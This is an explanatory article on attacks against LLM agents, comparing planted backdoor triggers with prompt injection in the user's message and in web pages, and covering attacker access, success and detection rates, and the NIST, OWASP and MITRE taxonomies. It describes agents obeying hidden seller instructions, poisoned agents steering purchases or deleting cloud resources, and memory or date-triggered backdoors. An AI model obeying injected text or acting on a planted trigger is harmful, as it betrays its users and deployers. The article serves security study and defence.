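# Attacks on LLM agents through the user's message and through the environment: access, success and detection

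## AI agents, planted triggers and injected instructions

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of system that produces the text in chat products such as ChatGPT. An agent calls tools such as a search engine, a web browser or a payment service, reads the results and chooses its next step, repeating this until the task is done, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a message. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent by its ability to perceive its environment, keep track of its state over many turns, carry out plans towards a goal, and change its environment through tools or messages to other agents.

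Manipulating an agent does more damage than manipulating a chatbot because agents can take actions. The attacker may get the agent to make a purchase, delete a file or forward an email, whereas a chatbot would only produce bad text. In a user-side attack, the manipulating text arrives in the user's message. In an environment-side attack, it is in the web pages, emails, files and tool results that the agent reads while working. Either kind of attack may rely on a trigger that someone planted in the agent earlier, or on an instruction that an ordinary agent wrongly obeys.

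### How an agent works through a task

Suppose an online shop runs a shopping agent. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that operates the agent and sets its rules. A customer asks the agent to buy running shoes in size 42 for less than 100 euros. The agent first writes that it needs a list of candidates. Researchers call this short piece of reasoning a thought. The agent then takes an action, searching the shop's catalogue, and the site returns a page of results. The agent writes another thought and opens a product, and the site returns the product page, with the seller's description and customers' reviews. After a few more rounds, the agent places an order and reports back.

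Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, write this loop in one line. They follow ReAct, a common agent design in which the model reasons in words before each action:

$$ta_i \sim \pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q,\ ta_{<i},\ o_{<i}), \qquad o_i = O(ta_i)$$

Here $q$ is the user's request, $ta_i$ is the thought and action at step $i$, and $o_i$ is the observation that follows, such as a results page. All earlier thoughts and actions are written $ta_{<i}$, and all earlier observations $o_{<i}$. The model's parameters, the numbers set by training, are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability distribution over possible next thoughts and actions that the model computes with them. The sign $\sim$ means that the agent draws from this distribution, so the same request can lead to different actions on different runs. The environment,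 $O$, takes the action and returns the next observation. At the first step there is no history, so the distribution depends only on $q$. At the last step, $N$, $ta_N$ contains the final answer. For simplicity, the formula omits the deployer's rules, which usually come before the request in a block of text called the system prompt.

The customer's words enter as $q$ before the first step and condition every step, so they can change the task from the first search. The seller's words enter as $o_2$, when the agent opens the product page, and can affect the agent only from step 3 onwards. Yang and colleagues build this difference into their definitions, so that a trigger in the request may change the agent's behaviour at any step, including the first, but a trigger in the environment always follows at least one normal step.

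Once the agent has read the seller's page, though, the notation gives the customer's request $q$ no more weight than the page $o_2$. If the agent is to treat the customer's words as orders and the seller's only as information, it must learn to do so in training, which sets $\theta$.

### Why the request and the web page arrive as one text

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. Software converts a conversation into such a sequence with a chat template, a set of formatting rules specific to the model. The template joins the deployer's rules, the customer's request, the agent's earlier output and the tool results, and inserts control tokens that mark where each message begins and whose it is. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* describes the result as "still just a sequence of tokens".

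In conventional software, a programmer can pass a database its command and a customer's entry separately, and the database will then never execute the entry. LLMs have no separate channel for data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many of the security weaknesses in LLM applications to this gap, since it lets an attacker put instructions where the application expects data. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, concludes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that programmers may never be able to prevent such attacks as completely as they can prevent attacks on databases, because an LLM has no internal division between data and instructions and only predicts the next token.

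Ordinary text cannot produce a genuine control token, so a model could identify who wrote any passage by finding the most recent control token and reading the role label beside it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that even a two-layer network could follow this rule. The models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, do not reliably follow it. The models also rely on content, treating a short command as evidence of a user and a block of structured data as evidence of a tool, and on formatting that resembles a message boundary. In ordinary training conversations, these cues agree with the role label, so a model can score almost perfectly while relying on them instead of the label.

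So part of the problem looks like a failure of learning, which better training might fix. But even a model that can tell where an instruction came from must also decline to follow it if the source has no authority. Developers train models to do this with an instruction hierarchy, in which the deployer's rules outrank the user's request, and the user's request outranks anything a tool returns.

### Planted triggers and injected instructions

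A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model or agent and that stays dormant until a trigger appears. The attacker plants it by poisoning, which means tampering with the training data, the model's parameters or the memory that the agent keeps between sessions. The trigger may be a word, an object or a condition. Its meaning does not matter, because the poisoning has already tied it to the behaviour. The triggers in *BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) include a phrase in a typed command, a button on a web page and a product in a shop's listings.

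Prompt injection is text that an unmodified model wrongly obeys as an instruction. NIST defines it as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input with a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. The injection is direct if the user supplies the text in $q$ and indirect if the text comes from the environment in some $o_i$. Because the attacker does not change $\theta$, the text itself must convey, openly or in disguise, what the attacker wants done.

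Running the same input through a clean copy of the model distinguishes a planted trigger from an injected instruction. The clean copy should ignore the trigger but remain vulnerable to the injection. Wang and colleagues tested only the trigger part of this comparison, using three untampered models in three kinds of task. The models carried out the attacker's operation in 0% of cases.

Crossing the two mechanisms with the two sides gives four cases:

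| | Text in the user's message | Text in the environment |
|---|---|---|
| **Backdoor trigger** (agent poisoned earlier) | The customer asks for "sneakers", and at that word the poisoned agent searches only for one brand. | The poisoned agent searches normally, but buys a certain brand as soon as it appears in the results, whatever the alternatives. |
| **Prompt injection** (agent unmodified) | A customer adds a line telling the shop's agent to disregard its pricing rules, and the agent grants a discount that the shop never offered. | A seller hides a line in a product description telling any shopping agent to order that shoe, and the agent orders it. |

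The two examples in the upper row adapt Yang and colleagues' shopping case, in which the brand is Adidas. The customer who types "sneakers" in that case is innocent. "User-side" describes where the decisive text appears, so the person who typed it may be the victim.

Researchers differ on whether a trigger should be rare. According to NIST's glossary, it must be rare in normal use, because otherwise it would disturb the system's ordinary performance and make users suspicious. Yang and colleagues expect that someone attacking an agent may instead choose a common phrase, so that ordinary people set off the backdoor unknowingly and the attacker profits. A rare trigger lets the attacker decide when the backdoor fires, with little risk of accidental discovery. A common trigger gives up that control to reach more people, which suits an aim like steering sales, where each individual deviation looks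 like a plausible choice.

Some attacks combine the mechanisms. NIST describes poisoning that turns a word or phrase into a universal jailbreak, an input that gets round the limits on what a model will produce. A user can then type the phrase with an ordinary request to get output the model would otherwise refuse. Chu describes a combination that starts in the environment. An agent retrieves a malicious document during a routine search, the document plants a false entry in the agent's long-term memory, and that entry influences an unrelated session weeks later.

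Even so, the distinction matters when choosing a defence. Chu criticises earlier surveys for sorting threats by type of attack, because one label then covers attacks that require protection in different parts of the system. In the shopping agent example, replacing the poisoned model with a clean one removes the backdoor from the parameters but leaves the instruction in the seller's description. A filter for instructions in web pages may catch that instruction, but it would miss a brand name used as a trigger, because the name contains no instruction.

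### Where the terms come from

The software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022 in a blog post, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). The day before, Riley Goodside had published examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 was given a passage to translate and instead followed an instruction in it. Willison named the attack after SQL injection, the corresponding attack on databases, and observed that developers were building products by joining their own instructions and their users' text into one string. Willison at first hoped for a fix like the one databases have, with separate inputs for instructions and data, but added a note in April 2023 calling this extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, with the current design of language models.

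Two months after Willison's post, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) tested prompt injection systematically in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. They took 35 prompts of the kind that applications used and tried to make GPT-3 either print text chosen by the attacker or reveal the application's instructions. Simple handwritten inputs achieved the first aim in up to 58.6% of attempts and the second in up to 23.6%. The attacker in these tests is a malicious user typing into the application, which is now called direct injection.

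Researchers began studying indirect prompt injection in 2023, after companies had connected language models to search engines and other sources of outside text. An attacker could now place instructions where a model was likely to retrieve them, without opening the application. NIST distinguishes direct from indirect injection by what the attacker controls. In direct injection the attacker can send queries to the model, while in indirect injection the attacker controls a resource that the model will read. NIST adds that indirect injection often harms the system's own user.

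Two papers from 2024 introduced terms for triggers in agents. Yang and colleagues classify backdoors by where the trigger appears, which is the user's request in a "Query-Attack" and content returned by the environment in an "Observation-Attack". Wang and colleagues classify them by what the attacker does. They call an attack "active" when the attacker types the trigger into an agent that someone else has deployed, and "passive" when the attacker cannot access the agent and places the trigger in its environment. The two classifications mostly coincide, but an innocent customer can set off a Query-Attack with no attacker present. Yang and colleagues also describe a "Thought-Attack", which alters only the intermediate steps and leaves the final answer correct, for instance by making the agent always use one particular translation service.

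### Three rates

Studies of these attacks report their results mainly as three percentages. Suppose testers send the shopping agent on 200 trips. On 50 of them, the product page contains an injected instruction to buy a certain shoe, and on the other 150 the page is harmless. The agent buys the attacker's shoe on 20 of the 50 trips. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, so here it is 20 out of 50, or 40%.

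Now the testers add a detector that screens each page before the agent reads it. It flags 45 of the 50 attack pages and 3 of the 150 harmless ones. The miss rate, the share of attacks that the detector lets through, is 5 out of 50, or 10%. The false alarm rate, the share of harmless inputs that it flags, is 3 out of 150, or 2%. If the detector blocks every page it flags, and the five missed attacks succeed at the original 40% rate, two will succeed, and the overall attack success rate falls to 4%. An attacker who can learn what the detector blocks will succeed more often.

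When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even at a false alarm rate of 2%. Among 100,000 pages of which 10 contain an attack, the same detector would catch 9 attacks and flag about 2,000 harmless pages, so roughly one alarm in 220 would be genuine.

Attack success rates from different studies are hard to compare because the studies count different things as an attempt. If an attack works 5% of the time, an attacker who makes 20 independent tries has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, so a study could report either figure for the same agent. Perez and Ribeiro noted early on that the randomness in GPT-3's output favours an attacker who tries again.

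The choice of tasks also matters, because a model may refuse a harmful task no matter who asks for it. Edelman and colleagues correct for this by giving the model the same tasks as genuine user requests. In one set of tests, GPT-5.4 carried out 47.8% of the malicious tasks when they arrived in a tool result and 49.8% when the user asked for them, so the forged requests were almost as effective as real ones.

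A backdoor's success rate means little without a second measurement on inputs that contain no trigger. Wang and colleagues report both, and their poisoned agents performed the attacker's operation on 0% of clean inputs. A shop that tested such an agent on everyday orders would see no sign of the backdoor unless an order or a page contained the trigger.

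## What the attacker must be able to do in each case

The success rates above are measured from the point when the text that triggers the attack reaches the agent. The attacker first has to get it there, and a backdoor also requires tampering with the agent beforehand. A customer who wants an undeserved discount from a shop's agent needs only an account, but making the word "sneakers" steer every purchase requires having influenced the agent's training.

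### Kinds of access

The NIST taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers by what they control. Direct injection requires query access (the ability to send messages to the model), while indirect injection requires control of something the model reads. Two further capabilities matter for backdoors: training data control (the ability to insert or alter some of the examples a model learns from) and model control (the ability to change the model's parameters, for instance because the developer has published them).

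To use a backdoor, an attacker must control the model, its training data or its stored memory, and must also have some way to get the trigger to the agent. The table compares the four cases on these requirements and on what the attacker knows, what they learn from a failed attempt and what traces they leave behind.

| | Planted trigger in the user's message | Planted trigger in the environment | Injection in the user's message | Injection in the environment |
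|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access to the agent as a user** | Yes for a secret trigger; no for a word that customers type anyway | No | Yes | No, though it helps with rehearsal |
| **Write access to something the agent reads** | No | Yes for a rare trigger; no for a brand already on sale | No | Yes |
| **Earlier access to weights, training data or memory** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Knowledge of the task** | The kind of task, at the time of poisoning | The kind of task, at the time of poisoning | Complete, since the attacker sets the task | A guess from the kind of page |
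| **Feedback on failed attempts** | The agent's replies, if the attacker types the trigger | Only effects visible from outside | The agent's replies | Only effects visible from outside |
| **Freedom to retry** | Until the deployer limits the account | Every time a poisoned agent meets the trigger | Until the deployer limits the account | Every time any agent reads the page |
| **Who usually bears the harm** | The deployer, or an innocent user | The user | The deployer or third parties | The user |
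| **Trace** | An account, perhaps an innocent person's, and the source of the model or data | The page, and the source of the model or data | An account and its log | The page, often without a known author |

Write access to the environment is often easy to get. A seller can list a product, a customer can leave a review, and anyone who knows the address can send an email that an agent will open. For planted triggers, the published threat models differ on whether the attacker needs write access at all. In the shopping task of Wang and colleagues, the attacker lists a particular product on the site, and in their web-navigation task the attacker embeds an invisible button in a page. Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot directly modify the agent's observations. Their poisoned agent is triggered when Adidas shoes appear in ordinary search results, so the attacker doesn't have to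 do anything once the agent is in use.

An outsider may also be able to get earlier access, though it sounds more demanding. ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, lists two routes in its entry *Poison Training Data*, through a supplier or after a break-in. Vassilev and colleagues describe a supply-chain route that requires no break-in. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and replace their content before the next developer downloads it. Publishers can guard against this by also releasing cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that developers can use to check whether a file has changed.

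An attacker who types the request knows the task, because the request defines it, but one who hides an instruction in the environment has to guess the task and the agent's tools. A shoe seller can assume that an agent on the product page is shopping for shoes, but an instruction to forward the customer's emails works only if the agent has an email tool. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) added techniques for discovering such details, including an agent's tool definitions and the events that activate it. An attacker who poisons a model has to anticipate the kind of task and how the agent calls its tools, because the poisoned training examples are whole sequences of actions.

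The feedback each attacker gets differs just as much. A malicious user reads each reply and rewords the next attempt, and MITRE's *LLM Prompt Crafting* describes adversaries who iterate until a prompt works consistently. Vassilev and colleagues add that query access varies by service. Some services show the probabilities the model assigned to its words or let users adjust how randomly it chooses them, and both can help an attacker. An attacker who writes a web page sees none of this. For a seller, the only sign that the hidden line worked is an order.

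Preparation can make up for some of that. According to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), adversaries can use published technical details to build a more realistic stand-in for the target model, and defenders have difficulty preventing offline preparation. If the agent is a public product, the attacker can open an account and send the agent to a test page. This leaves an account behind, but its activity need not resemble an attack on another customer. An attacker who poisons a model can prepare even more easily, because they can test the model at leisure before releasing it.

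A malicious user makes each new attempt through an account, and the deployer can limit the number of attempts. An attacker who hides an instruction on a page gets another try with every agent that reads it, without further work, because the instruction stays there.

### The formal difference between the two trigger positions

Yang and colleagues describe poisoning as training on altered traces. A trace records a task from the request to the final answer. The attacker looks for parameters that make the altered traces as probable as possible:

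$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(q^*,\,ta^*)\sim D^*}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N}\pi_\theta(ta_i^*\mid q^*,\ ta_{<i}^*,\ o_{<i}^*)\right]$$

Here $D^*$ is the set of poisoned traces, and asterisks mark the elements of those traces. The product of the step probabilities is the probability of the agent's whole sequence of thoughts and actions, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over $D^*$.

The position of the trigger determines what the altered traces look like. If a hat marks an altered element and $j$ is the number of normal steps before the agent misbehaves, the two kinds are

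$$\text{trigger in the request:}\quad (\hat q,\ ta_1,\dots,ta_j,\ \widehat{ta}_{j+1},\dots,\widehat{ta}_N),\qquad j\ge 0$$

$$\text{trigger in the environment:}\quad (q,\ ta_1,\dots,ta_j,\ \widehat{ta}_{j+1},\dots,\widehat{ta}_N),\qquad j\ge 1$$

When the trigger is in the environment, the request $q$ is written without a hat because it contains no trigger, so even a perfect check of the user's message would find nothing. The bound on $j$ is different because the agent has to act before it can observe anything.

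A trigger in the request can also take effect only after several steps. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a user tells the agent to delete one file. The agent lists the directory and moves into it as usual, then deletes every file there. If an agent first misbehaves at a later step, the trigger could therefore have been in either the request or the environment. An investigator can rule out the environment only if the agent's first action was already wrong.

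That inference depends on the agent starting with only the request, as it does in this notation. Some agents start when an email arrives, and the email may be part of the input before the agent acts. Others load notes from earlier sessions first. In such agents, text from the environment can influence step 1.

### A backdoor as a condition on the whole system

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, gives a definition broad enough for these agents. A backdoored agent follows one of two policies, depending on a condition $T$ that equals 1 when it holds and 0 when it does not:

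$$p_\theta(a\mid s)=T(s)\,p_{\text{mal}}(a\mid s)+\bigl(1-T(s)\bigr)\,p_{\text{benign}}(a\mid s),\qquad s=(x,e,m,h)$$

The agent's output or action is $a$. Only one of the two terms counts at a time. The situation $s$ includes everything the condition can refer to: the current conversation input $x$; the state of the environment $e$, including retrieved documents and tool descriptions; persistent memory or configuration $m$; and the harness $h$, which is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, credentials and permissions.

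The condition $T$ depends only on $x$ when the trigger is a word in the request, and only on $e$ when it is a brand in the search results. It can also depend on both. For example, a shopping agent might misbehave only when the customer asks for running shoes and a certain brand appears in the results. Matsuoka includes conditions that build up over several turns or depend on which tools are connected. There are too many combinations for testers to try them all, and a model that behaves well in a chat window may behave differently inside an agent.

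An attacker can produce the same malicious behaviour without changing the model's parameters $\theta$, by writing a dormant rule into the agent's memory, a document store or a plugin. "Earlier access" therefore includes write access to any of these, as well as access to the model. Replacing the model would not remove such a rule.

The person who plants the rule also doesn't have to be the one who triggers it. In Matsuoka's illustrative scenario, a company runs the same agent on developers' laptops and in its cloud administration, and a popular add-on carries a dormant rule. Months later, someone else puts the right combination of terms into a routine email about a technical incident. The agents that can only draft text do no direct damage, but those with cloud credentials delete whatever they can reach. Experiments support the individual steps, but Matsuoka found no public record, up to 5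 August 2026, of an attack that completed the whole sequence.

Matsuoka assumes that the attacker wants the malicious task to succeed when $T=1$, performance to stay normal when $T=0$, and accidental activations to be as rare as possible. Avoiding accidental activations makes sense for a secret trigger, but not for the common phrases that Yang and colleagues expect as triggers.

The equation describes a model's behaviour but not its cause. It also fits an unmodified model that obeys a hidden instruction, since that model acts differently when certain text is in $e$. Matsuoka keeps prompt injection separate because the injected text supplies the malicious policy at run time, so there is nothing planted to find. Injection and a planted policy can produce identical tool calls, so an investigator needs other evidence to distinguish them.

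### What the experiments take for granted

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that *BadAgent* assumes white-box access, meaning full access to the model's parameters, which requires very high permissions. They argue that a real attacker does not need access to the victim's weights, because the attacker can publish a poisoned model and wait for victims to use it, either as it is or after fine-tuning (further training) on their own data.

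The paper is right that the attacker does not have to break into the victim's systems. But the victim must choose the attacker's model over all the others on offer, and the experiments did not measure how often anyone would. The paper says that the scenario without further fine-tuning simulates direct use of ChatGPT, but that scenario fits models with downloadable weights much better, since anyone can upload a modified version of those. OpenAI runs ChatGPT with its own weights, and an outsider cannot substitute a poisoned copy.

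Adoption is a realistic way in for such models. Vassilev and colleagues observe that developers commonly build on models from third parties, and they cite research in which backdoors survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training. Still, the chance of success in practice is a product of three chances:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{adoption})\times P(\text{trigger arrives}\mid\text{adoption})\times P(\text{agent acts}\mid\text{both})$$

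Wang and colleagues report success rates of 85% and above, but these estimate only how often the attack works once a shop has adopted the poisoned model and the trigger product appears in a session. Suppose that one shop in 1,000 adopts the model and that the trigger product appears in a tenth of its sessions. If all shops have equal traffic, an 85% rate then means the attack succeeds in fewer than one in 10,000 sessions across all shops. An attacker could hardly rely on those odds to rob one particular shop, but might accept them if any victim will do, especially if a single large deployer adopts the model.

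These studies also give the attacker a lot of control over training. Wang and colleagues ran the fine-tuning themselves and poisoned half of the data in their main experiments. The lowest share they tried was 20%. In Yang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker creates the agent's training data or trains the agent. Someone who slips a few examples into a public dataset controls much less and cannot choose the training method. High success rates under full control do not show that this weaker attacker would succeed, although it may, since Vassilev and colleagues cite evidence that poisoning a relatively small portion of a dataset can be enough.

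In Wang and colleagues' computer-operation task, the attacker types a trigger into a command for an agent that manages files and user accounts. Anyone the deployer allows to give such commands could already do damage by asking for it directly. The backdoor therefore helps the attacker only if the agent would refuse the direct request, or if the attacker can insert a phrase into a command but can't control the rest of it.

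Studies of prompt injection can overstate the attacker's chances too. In the earlier example, the shopping agent bought the attacker's shoe on 20 of the 50 trips on which it read the hidden instruction. If real agents opened that page on one trip in 1,000, the attacker would succeed on 4 trips in 10,000. Some attacks also require access to the model's weights, because they use gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would change the output. If the developer keeps the weights private, the attacker has to search by trial and error or develop the text on another model and hope it also works on the target.

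### Who bears the harm, and whom the deployer can trace

When the attacker is the user, the harm falls on others. Vassilev and colleagues list three aims for such attacks. A user may want content that the developer restricts, which can harm third parties. A user may want the system prompt or private information that the agent should not reveal. With an agent, a user may also manipulate tool calls to compromise the systems behind it, which harms the deployer directly.

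Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that use hidden instructions to compromise a service's availability, its integrity or its users' privacy. The instructions might make the agent carry out a time-consuming task, suppress a source of information or forward emails to the attacker. The model's own user is often the victim, but the harm can spread to others. Vassilev and colleagues describe a malicious email that instructs an assistant to send similar emails to all the user's contacts. The deployer may also lose money, for instance by refunding an order that no customer wanted.

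Backdoors only partly fit this pattern. Yang and colleagues observe that, in earlier work on language models, only the attacker knew the trigger, and the main victim was the model's deployer. When the trigger is a common phrase, more of the harm falls on ordinary users.

Vassilev and colleagues mention that a deployer can act against a malicious user through monitoring and logging, bans, identity checks and limits on the number of queries, but they warn that restrictions on use can also hinder legitimate uses. These measures work because every attempt comes through an account. Banned users can come back under new names, but identity checks make that harder.

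Banning accounts does little to stop an attacker who writes a web page and has no account with the deployer. The defences that Vassilev and colleagues list for indirect injection deal with the text instead, by filtering instructions out of third-party data, marking untrusted passages, or giving different permissions to the models that read them. Complete anonymity is more plausible on the open web than in a marketplace, where the seller of the shoe, for example, has an account that the shop can close. An attack that sends stolen data somewhere also reveals an address, even if the attacker rented it under a false name.

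An attacker who hides an instruction on a public page risks other people finding it while it remains there, whereas a malicious user's attempts are visible only in the deployer's logs.

With a planted trigger, those logs may lead an investigator to the wrong person. If a customer types "sneakers" and the poisoned agent searches only for Adidas, the logged account belongs to the victim. The investigator has to trace where the model, its training data or its add-ons came from. Matsuoka's list of possible culprits includes the original developer, later fine-tuners, people who compress or merge models, maintainers of extensions and anyone who can contaminate the agent's memory.

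### Cases that strain the two-way division

Sorting attacks by where the text appears works best when the author of the text also delivers it. A customer who innocently types a common trigger word is one exception. The word is in the user's message, but the attacker needed no user account and may never learn that this customer exists.

Another exception occurs when a user copies a recommended prompt from a forum or opens a link that fills in the agent's message box. The attacker wrote the text, but the model receives it as the user's message. An agent that ranks the user's request above tool results will also rank the attacker's text above them, and a filter that screens only web pages will not examine it. The attacker has to persuade a person, much as in phishing, but does not need to place anything where the agent will find it. The harm usually falls on the user, whose account also appears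 in the log.

The attacker may instead be a company that supplies content to agents, such as a booking site or a search service. Its ordinary business gives it write access, and it may learn a good deal about the task from the queries it receives. It can also see much of what the agent does next on its site, so it gets better feedback than most people who write web pages. But the deployer knows who it is and can stop using it. If the same company runs the agent, it hardly needs an injection, because it writes the rules that outrank the user's request. Matsuoka makes a related point about privacy, noting that the provider of a hosted model needs no backdoor to keep the prompts people send to it.

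Finally, a trigger can occur without anyone supplying it. Matsuoka includes indicators of time among the possible triggers, so a poisoned agent could behave normally until a certain date, which it might read from the system prompt or a clock tool. The attacker then needs no access after the poisoning, and a search for suspicious messages or pages on the day of the attack would find none. Tests before that day would also miss the backdoor unless the testers changed the date.

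### How NIST, OWASP and MITRE draw the line

The main public taxonomies classify these cases differently because they divide attacks by different criteria. Vassilev and colleagues mainly consider whether the attacker is the system's primary user or a third party, and they place backdoors under poisoning.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten main risks in LLM applications. An earlier version of its entry on prompt injection, *LLM01*, attributed direct injection to a malicious user who overwrites or reveals the system prompt, and indirect injection to outside sources that an attacker can control. OWASP (2026) released the current edition on 3 August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), prompt injection now means input from a legitimate user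 or a malicious actor that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, so bad intent is no longer necessary. This definition covers a customer who pastes a stranger's prompt, but it is broad enough that it could also cover an innocent word that activates a backdoor.

MITRE divides *LLM Prompt Injection* into three subtypes. In *Direct* injection, the adversary enters the prompt as a user of the model. In *Indirect* injection, the prompt arrives through a separate data channel, such as a database or website. In *Triggered* injection, a user's action or an event in the victim's environment activates the prompt, often in an agent, and the prompt may already be in place by then. The last two subtypes overlap, since an email that hijacks an agent on arrival comes through a data channel and also depends on an event. "Triggered" here does not imply that the model has a backdoor.

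MITRE has a separate entry for backdoor triggers, *Insert Backdoor Trigger*, in which the adversary adds the trigger to data that the model will process. MITRE pairs it with *Poison AI Model*, which covers tampering with the weights, directly or through training. *Insert Backdoor Trigger* assumes that the adversary supplies the trigger, so it does not cover cases where the trigger is a common word that a customer types or a date.

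Applied to the cases above, the definitions give the following results:

| Case | Vassilev and colleagues | OWASP's definition as reported | MITRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer types an instruction to ignore the pricing rules | Direct injection | Prompt injection | Direct |
| A seller hides an instruction in a listing | Indirect injection | Prompt injection | Indirect |
| A customer opens a link that fills in an attacker's prompt | No exact fit: a third party wrote it, but it arrives as the user's message | Prompt injection | Triggered fits best |
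| An innocent customer types a planted trigger word | Poisoning | Arguably prompt injection | Poisoning, with no exact entry for the activation |
| A planted backdoor activates on a date | Poisoning | No clear fit, since nobody enters anything | Poisoning, with no exact entry for the activation |

Different organisations' counts of "direct" and "indirect" attacks may include different events. Incident reports are easier to compare if they record separately who wrote the text that manipulated the agent, which channel it came through, and whether anyone had tampered with the agent beforehand.

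## Poisoning experiments: triggers in the request, the web page, the system context and memory

A trigger's position determines who has to deliver it and may also affect how reliably the backdoor works. Researchers can test the effect on reliability by planting similar backdoors in copies of one model and putting the trigger in a different place for each copy. Few experiments isolate position this well, because most also change the task, the model or the planted behaviour.

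In all these experiments, the researchers plant the behaviour and supply the trigger themselves, so a high success rate shows that the attack can work but not how often anyone attempts it.

### One shopping task with two trigger positions

Yang and colleagues come closest to a matched comparison. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, on 1,866 recorded agent tasks, including 351 from WebShop, a simulated online shop. They added between 5 and 50 poisoned shopping traces to plant one of the two backdoors from the earlier shopping example. The trigger was either the word "sneakers" in the request or Adidas sneakers in the search results. They tested each agent on 100 requests for sneakers and counted the runs in which its thoughts and actions followed the planted pattern.

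| Poisoned examples | Success, trigger in the request | Success, trigger in the search results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean model) | 0% | 9% |
| 5 | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 100% | 78% |

The trigger in the request worked more often than the trigger in the search results at every number of poisoned examples. The real gap is slightly wider than the difference between the raw rates, because the clean model already bought Adidas sneakers in 9% of the search-results tests, even though the researchers tried to choose requests for which it would not. With 50 examples, poisoning raised the rate by 100 percentage points for the trigger in the request and by 69 for the trigger in the search results.

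Yang and colleagues say the gap arises because an agent finds it harder to notice and respond to a trigger in an observation than in a request. This explanation nearly restates the result. The gap may also arise because the two agents had to learn different things. One had to add "Adidas" to its first search, while the other had to pick out the brand on a page of products and pass over alternatives that might suit the customer better. The test requests also differed, because the second agent could be tested only on requests whose normal search results included Adidas sneakers. The experiment therefore compares two attacks that differ in more than the trigger's position.

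The gap also varies widely. With 10 examples it is 3 points, which could easily be chance with 100 requests per agent. With 20 examples it is 24 points, too large to be explained by chance in the test requests. But the paper gives only one figure per setting, so it does not show how much retraining would change the result. The right-hand column hardly changes between 10 and 30 examples and then jumps by 28 points, which is hard to explain by the number of examples alone.

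In two variations of the experiment, the trigger succeeded more often in the request than in the search results. When the researchers extended the trigger to other goods that Adidas sells, such as shirts and boots, 50 poisoned examples produced success rates of 68% for the request and 61% for the search results. They attribute the lower rates to clean training examples in which customers asked for such goods and the agent bought another brand. When they instead mixed about 3,800 general conversations into the training data, the rates were 99% and 64%. This hardly weakened the request trigger, although poisoned examples made up a much smaller share of the data.

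The ranking reverses for side effects on ordinary tasks. Yang and colleagues tested the agents on five other kinds of task and on 200 shopping requests that did not mention sneakers. With 50 poisoned examples, the score for answering questions from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, fell from 18.0 to 12.2 for the agent with the request trigger, but only to 17.6 for the other agent. Success on database tasks fell from 28% to 24% and 26% respectively. The researchers attribute the difference to the first agent having learned to change its very first thought, a habit that can carry over to other tasks, whereas the second agent always begins normally.

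Poisoning accounts for only part of that decline. The knowledge-graph score also fell, to 14.2, for a control model trained on 50 additional harmless traces for the same requests. On the shopping requests without sneakers, both poisoned agents scored slightly higher than the clean one. These side effects are small and uneven, so they would give a developer little reason to suspect a backdoor.

WebShop rewards each purchase according to how well it fits the request. When customers asked for sneakers, the average reward fell from 65 to 48 with the trigger in the request, and from 64 to 40 with the trigger in the results. But the poisoned agents completed 94% and 89% of these requests, compared with 86% for the clean model, so a shop that counted only completed orders would have missed the decline.

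The poisoned agents also bought Adidas products in response to at most 1% of the 200 requests that did not contain the trigger word "sneakers". The requests that led to these purchases were all for "shoes", probably because the model represents the two words in similar ways.

### Why BadAgent cannot settle the question

In *BadAgent*, Wang and colleagues planted backdoors in three models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, using two fine-tuning methods that adjust only a small part of a model. When the trigger was in a command typed to an operating-system agent, the attack succeeded in 85% to 100% of tests, depending on the model and method. When the trigger was on a web page, the attack succeeded in 91% to 100% of web navigation tests and 94% to 100% of shopping tests.

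These results cannot isolate the effect of the trigger's position, because each task tests triggers in either the user's request or the environment, but not both. In the operating-system task, the trigger never appears in a file or a command's output, and in the shopping task, it never appears in the customer's request. Any difference between the rates could therefore come from the task.

A further test shows that such a comparison can mislead, because the success rate also depends on the fine-tuning method. With the smallest share of poisoned data, 20%, and the method AdaLoRA, the typed trigger worked in only 35% of tests, compared with 86% for shopping and 91% for web navigation. With QLoRA, the rate was 100% in all three tasks, so the typed trigger's rate differed by 65 points between methods even though its position was the same. The AdaLoRA results alone would suggest that triggers in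 the user's message are harder to plant, the opposite of what Yang and colleagues found.

The paper is also unclear about how much of the data was poisoned in its main experiments. The text gives the share as 50%, but the table comparing different shares lists identical results under 100%. Either figure is far above the most that Yang and colleagues used, 12.5% of the shopping data and 2.6% of all the training data. The test sets were also small. Wang and colleagues held out a tenth of each task's data, about 35 examples for shopping, so a single result changes the rate there by almost 3 percentage points.

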